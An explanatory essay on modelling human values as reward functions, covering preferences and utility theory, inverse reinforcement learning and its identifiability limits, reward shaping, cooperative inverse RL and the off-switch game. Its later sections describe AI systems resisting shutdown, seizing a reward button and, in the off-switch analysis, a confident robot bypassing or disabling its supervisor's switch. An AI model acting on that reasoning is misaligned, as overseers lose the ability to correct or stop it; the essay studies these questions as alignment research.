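# Treating human values as a reward function in AI alignment

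## Values, preferences, utilities and rewards

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. The word "values" covers things as different as honesty, loyalty, fairness and a liking for quiet evenings, but a computer program needs something more definite. Many alignment researchers have borrowed from two fields that use a number to represent how good something is. Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on its choices, and reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to obtain as much of a numerical signal, the reward, as it can. The question "how can an AI act in accordance with human values?" then becomes "what reward function are humans maximizing, and how can a machine learn it?", where a reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state of the world or to each action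 taken in it.

Several steps lie between a value and a reward function, and keeping a promise is a good value on which to follow them.

### From a promise to a utility

Ruth has promised to help her friend Tom move house on Saturday. On Friday a colleague offers her a ticket to a concert in another city on Saturday evening. She would enjoy the concert far more than carrying boxes, but she turns the ticket down and helps Tom because she gave her word and he has planned his day around it. If Tom had rung on Friday night to say that his brother would do the lifting, she would have gone to the concert.

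An observer who wants data on Ruth's values can record that she chose the boxes over the concert on Saturday. Choices are appealing as data largely because they are easy to record, but the record leaves out the reasons. Ruth might have made the same choice because she dislikes the band or because she is afraid of Tom's temper.

The observer infers from Ruth's choice that she prefers helping Tom to hearing the concert. Economists who work with "revealed preferences" make this inference directly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of the whole practice, points out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or an all-things-considered judgment in its favour. Ruth, for example, likes the concert better but judges that she should help Tom. The paper also calls preference a "thin" concept, because it means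 only "better than" and leaves out why. Thick concepts, such as honesty, cruelty and keeping one's word, both describe and evaluate.

The thinness of the ranking matters when circumstances change. If Tom releases Ruth from the promise, her reasons favour the concert, but the recorded ranking still puts helping Tom first. The observer could fix the record by describing the option as "helping Tom while he is relying on a promise", but would need to understand promises already to know to add those words.

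A utility function replaces the ranking with numbers, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If only the order matters, 1 and 2 work as well as 1 and 1,000. For choices between gambles, the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter too. Suppose Ruth could have accepted the ticket and planned to leave Tom's at four, with some risk that the move would overrun and she would have to walk out on him. The worst outcome is walking out on Tom, the best is finishing the move and hearing the concert, and helping Tom but missing the concert is in between. We can assign the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. If Ruth finds missing the concert for certain exactly as good as a gamble with a 95% chance of the best outcome and a 5% chance of the worst, then missing the concert has a utility of 0.95, because 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

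Since the middle outcome has a utility of 0.95, she should refuse a gamble that has only an 80% chance of going well. If its utility were 0.5, she should accept the gamble, although the order of the three outcomes would be the same. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. On a scale from 10 to 30 instead of 0 to 1, the middle outcome would have a utility of 29.

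The utility function preserves Ruth's ranking, but it also assumes that she has an exchange rate between letting down a friend and missing some music. She may have one. She may also think that a promise can't be measured in concerts, in which case the number 0.95 represents an exchange rate she would have declined to give.

### Rewards, returns and the RL sense of "value"

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary, for which Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, provide the standard textbook treatment. Time passes in steps. At each step the agent is in some state, a description of its situation, and takes an action. Its policy is the rule for what it does in each state. The reward function R gives a number to the state and action at that step, and the return is the sum of those numbers from the present onwards:

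$$G_t = R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma R(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + \gamma^2 R(s_{t+2}, a_{t+2}) + \dots$$

Here s and a are the state and the action, t counts the steps, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum of the rewards, which works for tasks that end. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

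In RL, a "value function" gives the return an agent can expect if it starts in a given state and follows a given policy. This sense of "value" is unrelated to human values. A robot near its charging point, for example, may be in a high-value state. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that papers on RLHF, a method that fits a reward to human comparisons of outputs, use "value" in both senses and do not always distinguish them.

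Standard RL uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Suppose Ruth is at a concert on Saturday evening, breaking a promise she made to Tom on Tuesday. If the state describes only the hall and the music, the reward is the same as if she had never promised. The designer can fix this by adding "has an outstanding promise to Tom" to the state and subtracting reward when Ruth breaks the promise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that such repairs are possible, but they object that without careful engineering of the state, reward functions cannot easily express preferences that extend over time, such as the desire to keep a promise. The designer has to know beforehand which facts about the past matter: that Ruth promised, that Tom has not released her, and perhaps that he did not trick her into it.

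When rewards are added up, enough good concerts will outweigh a penalty of 5 for breaking a promise. Discounting also makes later promises count for less, which nobody may have intended. With γ = 0.9, a promise due in ten steps weighs about a third as much as one due today. Perhaps Ruth does care less about distant promises, but the discount factor is not evidence that she does. Lambert traces it to optimal control and early RL, where designers worked with clearly defined goals.

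People accept these losses in exchange for practical benefits. Choices can be observed, rankings let one compare options, utilities handle risk, and rewards give a learning system feedback at every step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to replace much of this framework but concede that its compactness is a merit. A complete list of someone's comparisons between possible histories of the world would leave out less, but it would be impossibly long and would give little guidance in situations it didn't cover.

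### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees

The step from preferences to utilities rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each, and where the prizes may be further lotteries. Four axioms constrain the preferences:

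- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person ranks one above the other or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the same chance of some third outcome C is mixed into both.

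Given a finite set of outcomes, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

The proof follows the method that gave Ruth her 0.95. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, so we can give the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Continuity ensures that for every outcome in between, there is an equally good gamble on the best and the worst. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. Independence then lets us replace every prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent gamble. This reduces each lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, and the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance.

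So the numbers come from the preferences. Breaking the promise scores 0 because Ruth puts it last, so the score can't explain why she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* identifies a separate and controversial premise, the Reality Condition, which says that a description that fits someone's preferences also describes what goes on in her mind. Several philosophers reject it because the same preferences also fit a description of her as someone who fails to maximize expected utility and whose beliefs break the laws of probability. The theorem gives no reason to favour one description over the other.

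Completeness is the axiom most relevant to values, and how much it demands depends on what "preference" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that if preferences are just choices, completeness holds automatically, since a person who has to choose will choose something. If preferences are judgments about which option is better, a person may have no such judgment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. That person will eventually stay or go, but may never judge either option better. Decision theorists disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to satisfy the axioms at all.

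The theorem also does not guarantee a reward function. It assigns utilities to outcomes, and an outcome may be a whole history, such as Ruth making a promise, Tom relying on her, and Ruth coming. A utility function over histories can rank promise-keeping as Ruth does. Getting a reward function also requires assuming that the utility of a history can be split into separate numbers for each step, which none of the four axioms implies. Lambert says that, in theory, the theorem allows designers to build reward functions from preferences, but that RL research rarely uses the modified framework that would accommodate it.

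### The preferentist approach

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call approaches to alignment "preferentist" if they treat preferences as basic. They identify four preferentist theses, which they present as a cluster of views rather than a single doctrine, and they hold that most alignment methods assume at least two of them.

One descriptive thesis is that human behaviour is roughly the maximization of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. Many papers on recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product, rely on this thesis when they assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding. That assumption is doubtful when, for example, a user is still watching videos at two in the morning.

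Another claim is that being rational means maximizing expected utility, and that researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard. The best-known application is the shutdown problem. Researchers modelled an advanced AI as a utility maximizer and showed that, for a wide range of goals, a system that knows about its off switch has reason to keep people from using it. Much of the later work looked for safer utility functions or ways to learn the correct one.

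The remaining theses concern the target of alignment. Under one of these, a system acting for one person, its "principal", is aligned when it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for a travel planner that learns how a customer trades price against time and comfort, because people planning a trip are usually willing to make such trades. They object to extending the model to a general assistant that advises on a choice like emigration, where an assistant with a complete ranking of the options would steer the person towards one that the person has not judged to be better.

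For a system that serves many people, alignment means satisfying their preferences in aggregate. The usual theoretical support is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the AI satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, if they all share the same beliefs, and if the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The weights are hard to choose because each person's utility scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. Two people can rank every gamble identically even if one finds the best outcome wonderful and the other finds it only the least bad. It is also hard to know what people are reporting when they state a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, and their combined answers measure expected enjoyment quite well.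 The answers are a much weaker guide to whether the model should write the stories, because nobody asked the users about the law or the writers.

### Four claims in one framing

Each preferentist thesis concerns a different use of preferences. When researchers describe alignment as learning the human reward function, they also conflate four claims with different kinds of evidence for and against them.

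| Claim | What bears on it | How it could fail for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Values are preferences | Argument about what it is to value something | Her ranking follows from the promise, and changes when Tom releases her |
| Preferences fit a single number | Whether the axioms hold and, for a reward, whether the number splits into steps | She has no exchange rate between loyalty and music |
| Data can recover that number | Whether rival numbers predict the same data | Her Saturday fits loyalty and fear of Tom equally well |
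| Training needs a number | What training methods can do | A system learns to keep promises from examples or written rules |

A person can accept any of these claims and doubt the others. Someone may believe that Ruth does have a utility function but that no amount of watching her would reveal exactly what it is. An engineer may train a model on a numerical score without having an opinion on whether human values are numerical. The dispute over the last claim is about whether training needs a number that represents how good the system's behaviour is. Nearly all neural network training reduces some number, the error on the training data, so the use of a number is not itself in dispute. Each of the seven cases that follow tests one or more of these claims, and a result against one may not affect the others.

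Researchers can move between the claims without noticing, through what might be called problem substitution. They start with a question too vague to work on and instead work on a related one that has a known method. Much good science starts this way, and solving the related question often helps with the original. It becomes a problem when researchers present the answer to the related question as an answer to the original. The two questions can be far apart. Lambert describes RLHF as having roots in value alignment, but says that in practice researchers motivate and study it by how well models perform particular skills, not by how closely they match particular values.

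A learned reward function can predict a person's choices well for a long time before anyone notices that it differs from her values. A system that learned a reward function from how Ruth spent her Saturdays over many years might predict nearly all of them correctly, and still send her to carry boxes the morning after Tom told her not to come.

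## Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour, assuming that what a person or animal does comes close to maximizing some reward. This makes IRL the most direct test of the claim that a reward function can be recovered from data about choices.

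Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, posed the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour in *Learning agents for uncertain environments* (1998). Andrew Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal and how to compute one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to earlier work in engineering and economics. The engineer Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover a controller's cost function by watching it act optimally, and economists in the 1970s estimated utility functions from observed decisions.

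### What the reward was for

Ng and Russell had two uses in mind. The first was finding out what a natural system, such as a foraging bee or a singing bird, is optimizing. A biologist can guess that a bee seeks nectar, but the bee may also weigh nectar against flight distance and predators, and the biologist has to estimate those weights from its flights. The second was apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill by observing an expert. Most people who drive well can easily demonstrate good driving but would struggle to write down what it consists of, with the right weight on speed, comfort and the distance to the next car.

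An apprentice could also copy the expert's policy directly, without inferring a reward. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Ng and Russell preferred to infer the reward because they considered it the most succinct and transferable definition of a task. A policy for driving to work needs an instruction for every junction, while the reward may need little more than a number for arriving and a penalty for each minute. If the council closes a road, the old instructions no longer work, but a machine that has the reward can plan a new route. Ng and Russell took this idea from reinforcement learning, which presupposes it, and did not derive it from evidence about people.

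Cao and colleagues connect the same reasoning to a 1976 argument by the economist Robert Lucas. Lucas warned that patterns in people's past decisions are a poor guide to the effects of a new government policy, because people decide differently once the rules change. To predict what they will do under new rules, an economist needs to know their goals, so on this view the reward matters most when circumstances change.

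### Which rewards fit a policy

Ng and Russell's basic result covers a world with a finite number of states, in which the reward depends only on the state. The observer knows the person's whole policy π and knows how likely each action is to lead to each state. The policy is optimal for a reward R if and only if

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

R lists the reward for each state. P_a is a table whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. P_π is the corresponding table for the person's behaviour, so its row for each state comes from the table for the action the person takes there. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged, and γ is the discount factor.

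The middle part of the formula is shorthand for an infinite sum:

$$(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R = R + \gamma P_\pi R + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 R + \dots$$

This gives the value of each state, in the RL sense, if the person acts as usual. Multiplying it by P_π gives the expected value of the next state if they continue to do so, and multiplying it by P_a gives the expected value of the next state if they take action a once instead. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the usual action leads to at least as high an expected value as any alternative. The reward for the current state cancels because the person receives it whatever they do next.

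If every entry of R is zero, the left side is zero and the inequality holds for every policy in every environment. Any behaviour is optimal for someone who cares about nothing, so no behaviour can rule out that a person cares about nothing. The same is true of any reward that is equal in all states. There are usually infinitely many other rewards that fit, since any weighted average of two rewards that fit also fits. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for all of their algorithms.

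### Two states and a toll

The smallest interesting case has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch, which always succeed. The discount factor is 0.9. We observe a person who always goes to B and stays there. What can we infer about the rewards R_A and R_B?

Staying in B forever is worth R_B × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10R_B. Starting in A and moving to B is worth R_A + 9R_B. For the policy to be optimal, B must be worth at least as much as A, so 10R_B ≥ R_A + 9R_B, or R_B ≥ R_A. The data imply only that inequality, so a gap of 0.1 between the two rewards fits as well as a gap of 1, and watching the person go to B another thousand times would not change that.

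Suppose that entering B now carries a penalty of 3, in the same units as the rewards, and a person in A asks a machine whether to go. Going to B is worth R_A + 9R_B − 3, and staying in A is worth 10R_A. The person should go only if 9(R_B − R_A) is more than 3, so the gap R_B − R_A must be more than 1/3. If the gap is 0.1, moving gains 0.9 before the penalty, so the machine should advise staying. If the gap is 1, moving gains 9 before the penalty, so the machine should advise going.

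Without the toll, the choice between these two rewards makes no difference, since going to B is best under both. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) generalizes this point. Its algorithm may never find the expert's reward, but it is guaranteed to learn a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, as measured by that unknown reward. This guarantee is enough for an apprentice that does the same job in the same conditions. It gives much less support to Ng and Russell's reason for wanting a reward, which was that a reward transfers to new conditions.

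### How researchers pick one reward

Ng and Russell dealt with degeneracy by favouring, among the rewards that fit, those that make the observed policy beat its alternatives by a wide margin. In each state, they took the difference in value between the observed action and the next best one. They then maximised the sum of these differences minus a penalty for large rewards. A cap on the size of any reward stops the total from growing without limit. The problem is linear, so linear programming solves it efficiently.

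In the two-state case, the margin is R_B − R_A in each state, so the total is 2(R_B − R_A). Suppose rewards must lie between −1 and 1. If the penalty is less than 2 per unit of reward, the best solution sets R_B to 1 and R_A to −1, the largest gap allowed. If the penalty is more than 2, the best solution sets both to zero. With a toll of 3, the advice is to go under the first solution and to stay under the second. The person's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the advice depends on the researcher's choice of penalty.

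*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models a person who usually chooses well, rather than one who always maximizes reward. Many distributions over possible routes will match the averages in a set of demonstrations, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least about everything else. When the result of each action is certain, this makes the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its total reward. A route with a total reward higher by 1 is then about 2.7 times as likely. Boltzmann rationality is alignment researchers' name for the general assumption that people choose better options exponentially more often.

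Maximum-entropy IRL rules out the all-zero reward for a person who heads for B nine times out of ten, because a person who cared about nothing would wander at random. It also lets the observer use how often a person makes a choice as evidence of how strongly they prefer it. But it adds assumptions. Cao and colleagues compare its formula with the behaviour of an agent that plans ahead and sometimes varies its choices, and find that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator, whose choices depend only on the immediate reward of each action.

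A third approach keeps all the candidates. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine prior knowledge with the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over rewards. This makes the ambiguity explicit, and uncertainty about the reward later became central to Russell's proposals for safe AI. However, where the data can't distinguish between candidates, their relative probabilities depend only on the prior. Suppose a person never makes mistakes and always goes to B. If every gap from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the average gap is 0.5 and the machine should advise paying the toll. If the range was 0 to 0.5, the average is 0.25 and the machine should advise against it.

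### Reward shaping

Some rewards are harder still to tell apart, because they make the same behaviour optimal even when the environment changes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied these rewards for a different purpose in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a year before the IRL paper. Engineers often add bonuses to a reward so that a system learns faster, for example by rewarding a robot for each step towards its goal. But if the robot loses nothing for stepping away again, it can collect bonuses for ever by walking in circles.

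Their solution is to give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay the following bonus for a move from s to s′:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The robot now loses reward for stepping away. Along any path, the potential of each state the robot passes through appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel after discounting. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. No action can affect this amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any change to the reward other than adding such bonuses, multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant may make the system learn a worse policy in some environment.

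For IRL, this means that an observer can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions. Let R_A be 0 and R_B be 1 in the two-state world, and add a potential of 0 for A and 10 for B:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 |
| Go from B to A | 1 | −9 |

The original reward describes someone who enjoys every day in B. The shaped reward describes someone who is delighted to arrive, feels nothing while there and would hate to leave. These two people care about different things, but with a discount factor of 0.9, both will pay any toll below 9 to enter B and refuse any toll above 9.

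The two people behave differently if they become less patient. With a discount factor of 0.5, the days in B are worth only 1 in total to the first person, who will refuse to pay a toll of 3. The second person still gets 9 on arrival and will pay it.

### What several environments can fix

The obvious way to reduce ambiguity is to watch the same person in more than one situation. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied how much ambiguity this can remove if the observer may design the environments. They distinguished two kinds of ambiguity. "Representational" ambiguity arises because a reward, like a utility, has an arbitrary zero and unit. They see no reason to remove it, since they regard (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) as the same reward. The remaining ambiguity, which they call "experimental", comes from not having seen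 enough, and the right experiments can eliminate it.

The procedure first finds the best and worst states. It puts states into pairs and lets the person stay in one state of a pair or switch to the other, as in the two-state example, and each round eliminates half of the candidates. It then scores every other state by the method that gave Ruth's wish to help Tom a utility of 0.95, with the gamble on the best and worst states built into the environment. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the allowed error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough.

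Amin and Singh concede that nobody has such control over another agent's world, so they also tested an observer who could only build walls in a maze. One of the maze's 100 squares was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After a single maze, even the best of the many versions of the standard method they tried was wrong by more than 5 about the value of at least one square. They report that they could recover the true values effectively with a sequence of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible.

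The choice of units is harmless only when the model includes everything the person cares about. In the toll example, whether the gap is 0.1 or 1 is a matter of units until there is a toll to compare it with. To learn the size of the gap, an observer has to watch the person face tolls. A person who pays 3 to enter B reveals a gap of at least 1/3. Amin and Singh also assume that reward depends only on the state, which excludes shaped rewards because they depend on the move.

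Cao and colleagues drop that assumption and let the reward depend on both state and action. Their agent varies its choices, as in maximum-entropy IRL, but plans ahead. A coefficient λ sets how random its choices are. They prove that for any observed policy π and any list of state values v that the observer cares to invent, exactly one reward produces both:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

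Here T(s′|s,a) is the probability of reaching s′ after action a in state s. The last two terms are a shaping bonus with its signs reversed. Some freedom in the reward has to remain. With two states and two actions, there are four rewards to find, but the observer sees only two independent action frequencies, one in each state. That leaves two numbers free, one for each state.

The ambiguity arises because a person may choose an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and a policy mixes the two. Cao and colleagues separate them by observing behaviour under the same reward with two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments, which determines the reward up to a constant. The pair must be "value-distinguishing", which roughly means that no shaping in one environment looks the same as some other shaping in the second. For instance, the condition fails if actions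 do not affect where the person ends up. The two-state world meets it with any two different discount factors, which is why a loss of patience distinguished the person who enjoys living in B from the one who enjoys arriving there.

This result is strong in theory but hard to apply to people. An observer would need to find one person whose patience changes while their values stay the same, or two people with the same values but different patience, and to know both discount factors. Cao and colleagues add that small errors in the estimated policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward if the two situations are too similar.

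A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. Kim and colleagues (2021), whose analysis Cao and colleagues extend, studied tasks that end after a fixed number of steps and have a reward function that stays the same throughout. On the last step only the immediate reward matters, while on earlier steps future rewards matter too, so changes in behaviour as the deadline approaches help to separate immediate from future rewards. Whether this works also depends on how the environment's states are connected. If the person always alternates between two groups of states, for example, raising the rewards in one group and lowering them in the other may not affect any decision, so an observer can't tell the two sets of rewards apart.

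In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) propose a setting closer to ordinary life, where a machine acts for a person in one task after another. Whenever the machine surprises the person by doing worse than they would have, they demonstrate what they wanted. The aim is to keep the number of surprises low. For example, a machine that believes the gap is 0.1 would stay in A when the toll is 3, and the person's correction would rule out every gap below 1/3.

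How much ambiguity matters therefore depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues (2023) made this precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They catalogued which changes to a reward would leave each of many kinds of data the same, and which would leave the things computed from the reward the same. They also extended the 1999 shaping result to the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task. A data source is good enough for a purpose if every change it fails to detect makes no difference to that purpose. For example, observing someone go to B is good enough for a machine that will go to B on their behalf, but not for one that must decide about a toll.

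### Assuming that the person's rationality is known

All of these results assume that the observer already knows how the person turns rewards into actions. Ng and Russell assume the person never makes a mistake, while Cao and colleagues assume the person chooses with a known degree of randomness and a known discount factor. The inferred reward depends heavily on these assumptions. Suppose reward depends only on the state, and someone chooses B over A nine times out of ten. In Cao and colleagues' model, the logarithm of the odds, about 2.2, equals 0.9 times the gap divided by λ. If λ is 1, the gap is about 2.4, and the person should pay the toll. If λ is 0.1, the gap is about 0.24, and they should not.

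If the person in the two-state example is perfectly rational, every reward that fits their behaviour makes B at least as good as A, and a few well-chosen tolls would narrow down the size of any difference. The ambiguity is worse if the observer doesn't know how rational the person is, because the person might prefer A and reliably go to the wrong place.

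## Assistance games make the machine uncertain about the human's reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine only observes the person, who acts as if unobserved. In an assistance game, both act in the same world, and the machine has to maximize the person's reward without knowing what that reward is. The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, but much of the motivation came from a separate discussion about what a very capable machine would do if its designers gave it a slightly wrong goal.

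### Machines with utility functions

Steve Omohundro, in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), described advanced machines as rational agents with utility functions and argued that most goals would lead such agents to the same few subgoals, including self-preservation. "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates his argument with a remark of Russell's: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A coffee-fetching machine has a reason to disable its off switch even if it doesn't fear death, because it will fetch less coffee if someone turns it off.

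If a machine resists correction, its designers have to get the goal right the first time. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2011 that this would be hard because a short phrase such as "a good future" hides many details of what people care about. A machine with a simple goal would leave most of them out. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) on the danger of writing values directly into a machine, where a mistake could have very bad consequences. The alternative is to have the machine learn values as it develops, somewhat as children do. Nate Soares called this the value learning problem.

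Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value" (2011) argues that reinforcement learning (RL) is poorly suited to giving machines human values, because the pursuit of reward would often set an agent against the people it was supposed to serve. If an operator delivers the reward by pressing a button, for example, a capable agent could get more reward by taking control of the button. Bostrom similarly objected that an RL agent's final goal is still the reward, whatever it learns.

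Dewey instead proposed a "value learner", which assigns probabilities to a set of possible utility functions. Its designers specify what counts as evidence for each function. To choose an action, the agent considers every possible future history of its observations and actions. It weights each history by its probability given the action, and scores it by its expected utility, using the probabilities the utility functions would have if that history occurred. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that can bring a sandwich to someone's home or workplace. Under this rule, an action that uncovers evidence about where the person wants the sandwich can be worth taking.

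Some readers objected at the time that an RL agent with a suitable reward rule could behave exactly the same way. Dewey disagreed, because a reward maximizer tries to bring about a world in which it receives reward, whatever else happens there. Both sides assumed that a machine's goal is a number to maximize, but they disagreed about whether the number should measure the world or a signal that reaches the machine.

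### Who moves and who knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from two flaws in using IRL for alignment. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning may learn that the person's reward includes coffee, but the robot shouldn't want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximizing the person's reward. Second, IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare supplies are and let it practice, even if the first cups are bad.

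Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the formal version of an assistance game, has two players, a human H and a robot R. Before play begins, chance picks the starting state and a reward parameter θ, which stands for whatever determines the human's reward. The human sees θ. The robot knows only how likely each value of θ was. At every step both players see the state and each other's past actions, and both choose an action. They share one objective:

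$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Both the human and the robot gain if the robot learns θ, so neither needs an extra incentive to teach or to learn. An ordinary RL agent receives its reward as a signal at each step, whereas this robot has to estimate the reward, which is a fact about the human.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example to show that an expert's demonstration is not the best way to teach. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two of one kind or one of each. The robot then works alone and can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

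Suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot initially considers every value equally likely. If the human ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each would be worth only 1. A robot that expects her to ignore it infers that θ is below 0.5. The average of the remaining values is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

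Making one of each leads to a total reward of 51, while making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore better than two staples whenever θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it is better than two paperclips whenever θ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. So when a robot is built to learn from expert behaviour, the person has a reason to depart from that behaviour.

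In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a robot use maximum-entropy IRL to learn about a map with several rewarding areas. The expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A demonstration designed for teaching also visited the other good area. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot performed better after teaching demonstrations than after expert ones.

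The best pair of policies depends on the two players agreeing in advance how each will act and interpret the other's actions. The researchers concede that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan. Computing the best pair is also hard, even though the robot only needs to track the state and its probabilities for θ.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game applies the same idea to Omohundro's worry. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human. It can take the action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

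Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by leaving its off switch alone, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

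Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human is rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Free information can't make a rational decision maker worse off on average, and the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good.

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, the value of waiting is

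$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1 - e) + 0.4 \times (-10) \times e = 6 - 10e$$

This exceeds 2 only if e is below 0.4. With payoffs of +10 and −10, a robot that thinks the action is more likely good than bad should wait only if the human's chance of error is lower than its own chance of being wrong. At 60% confidence, it should accept a fairly unreliable supervisor, but at 99% confidence it should bypass anyone who errs more than once in a hundred decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

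They also study a Boltzmann-rational human, who makes most of their mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting over the best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how sharply the human distinguishes good actions from bad ones. The second term is the value that would be lost if overrides happened at random, regardless of U.

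*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that it is typically unrealistic to assume normally distributed beliefs and Boltzmann-distributed errors. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) modelled a human of limited rationality who sends messages about their preferences. They again found that an AI system must be uncertain about the human's utility to leave its off switch alone, and they extended the analysis to options that the human can't compare.

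A robot that knows almost nothing about what people want is safe to interrupt but not much use, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that usefulness falls more steeply when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their model the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about the action in some other way, it might disable the switch first, then learn more and decide.

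### When the right answer is missing

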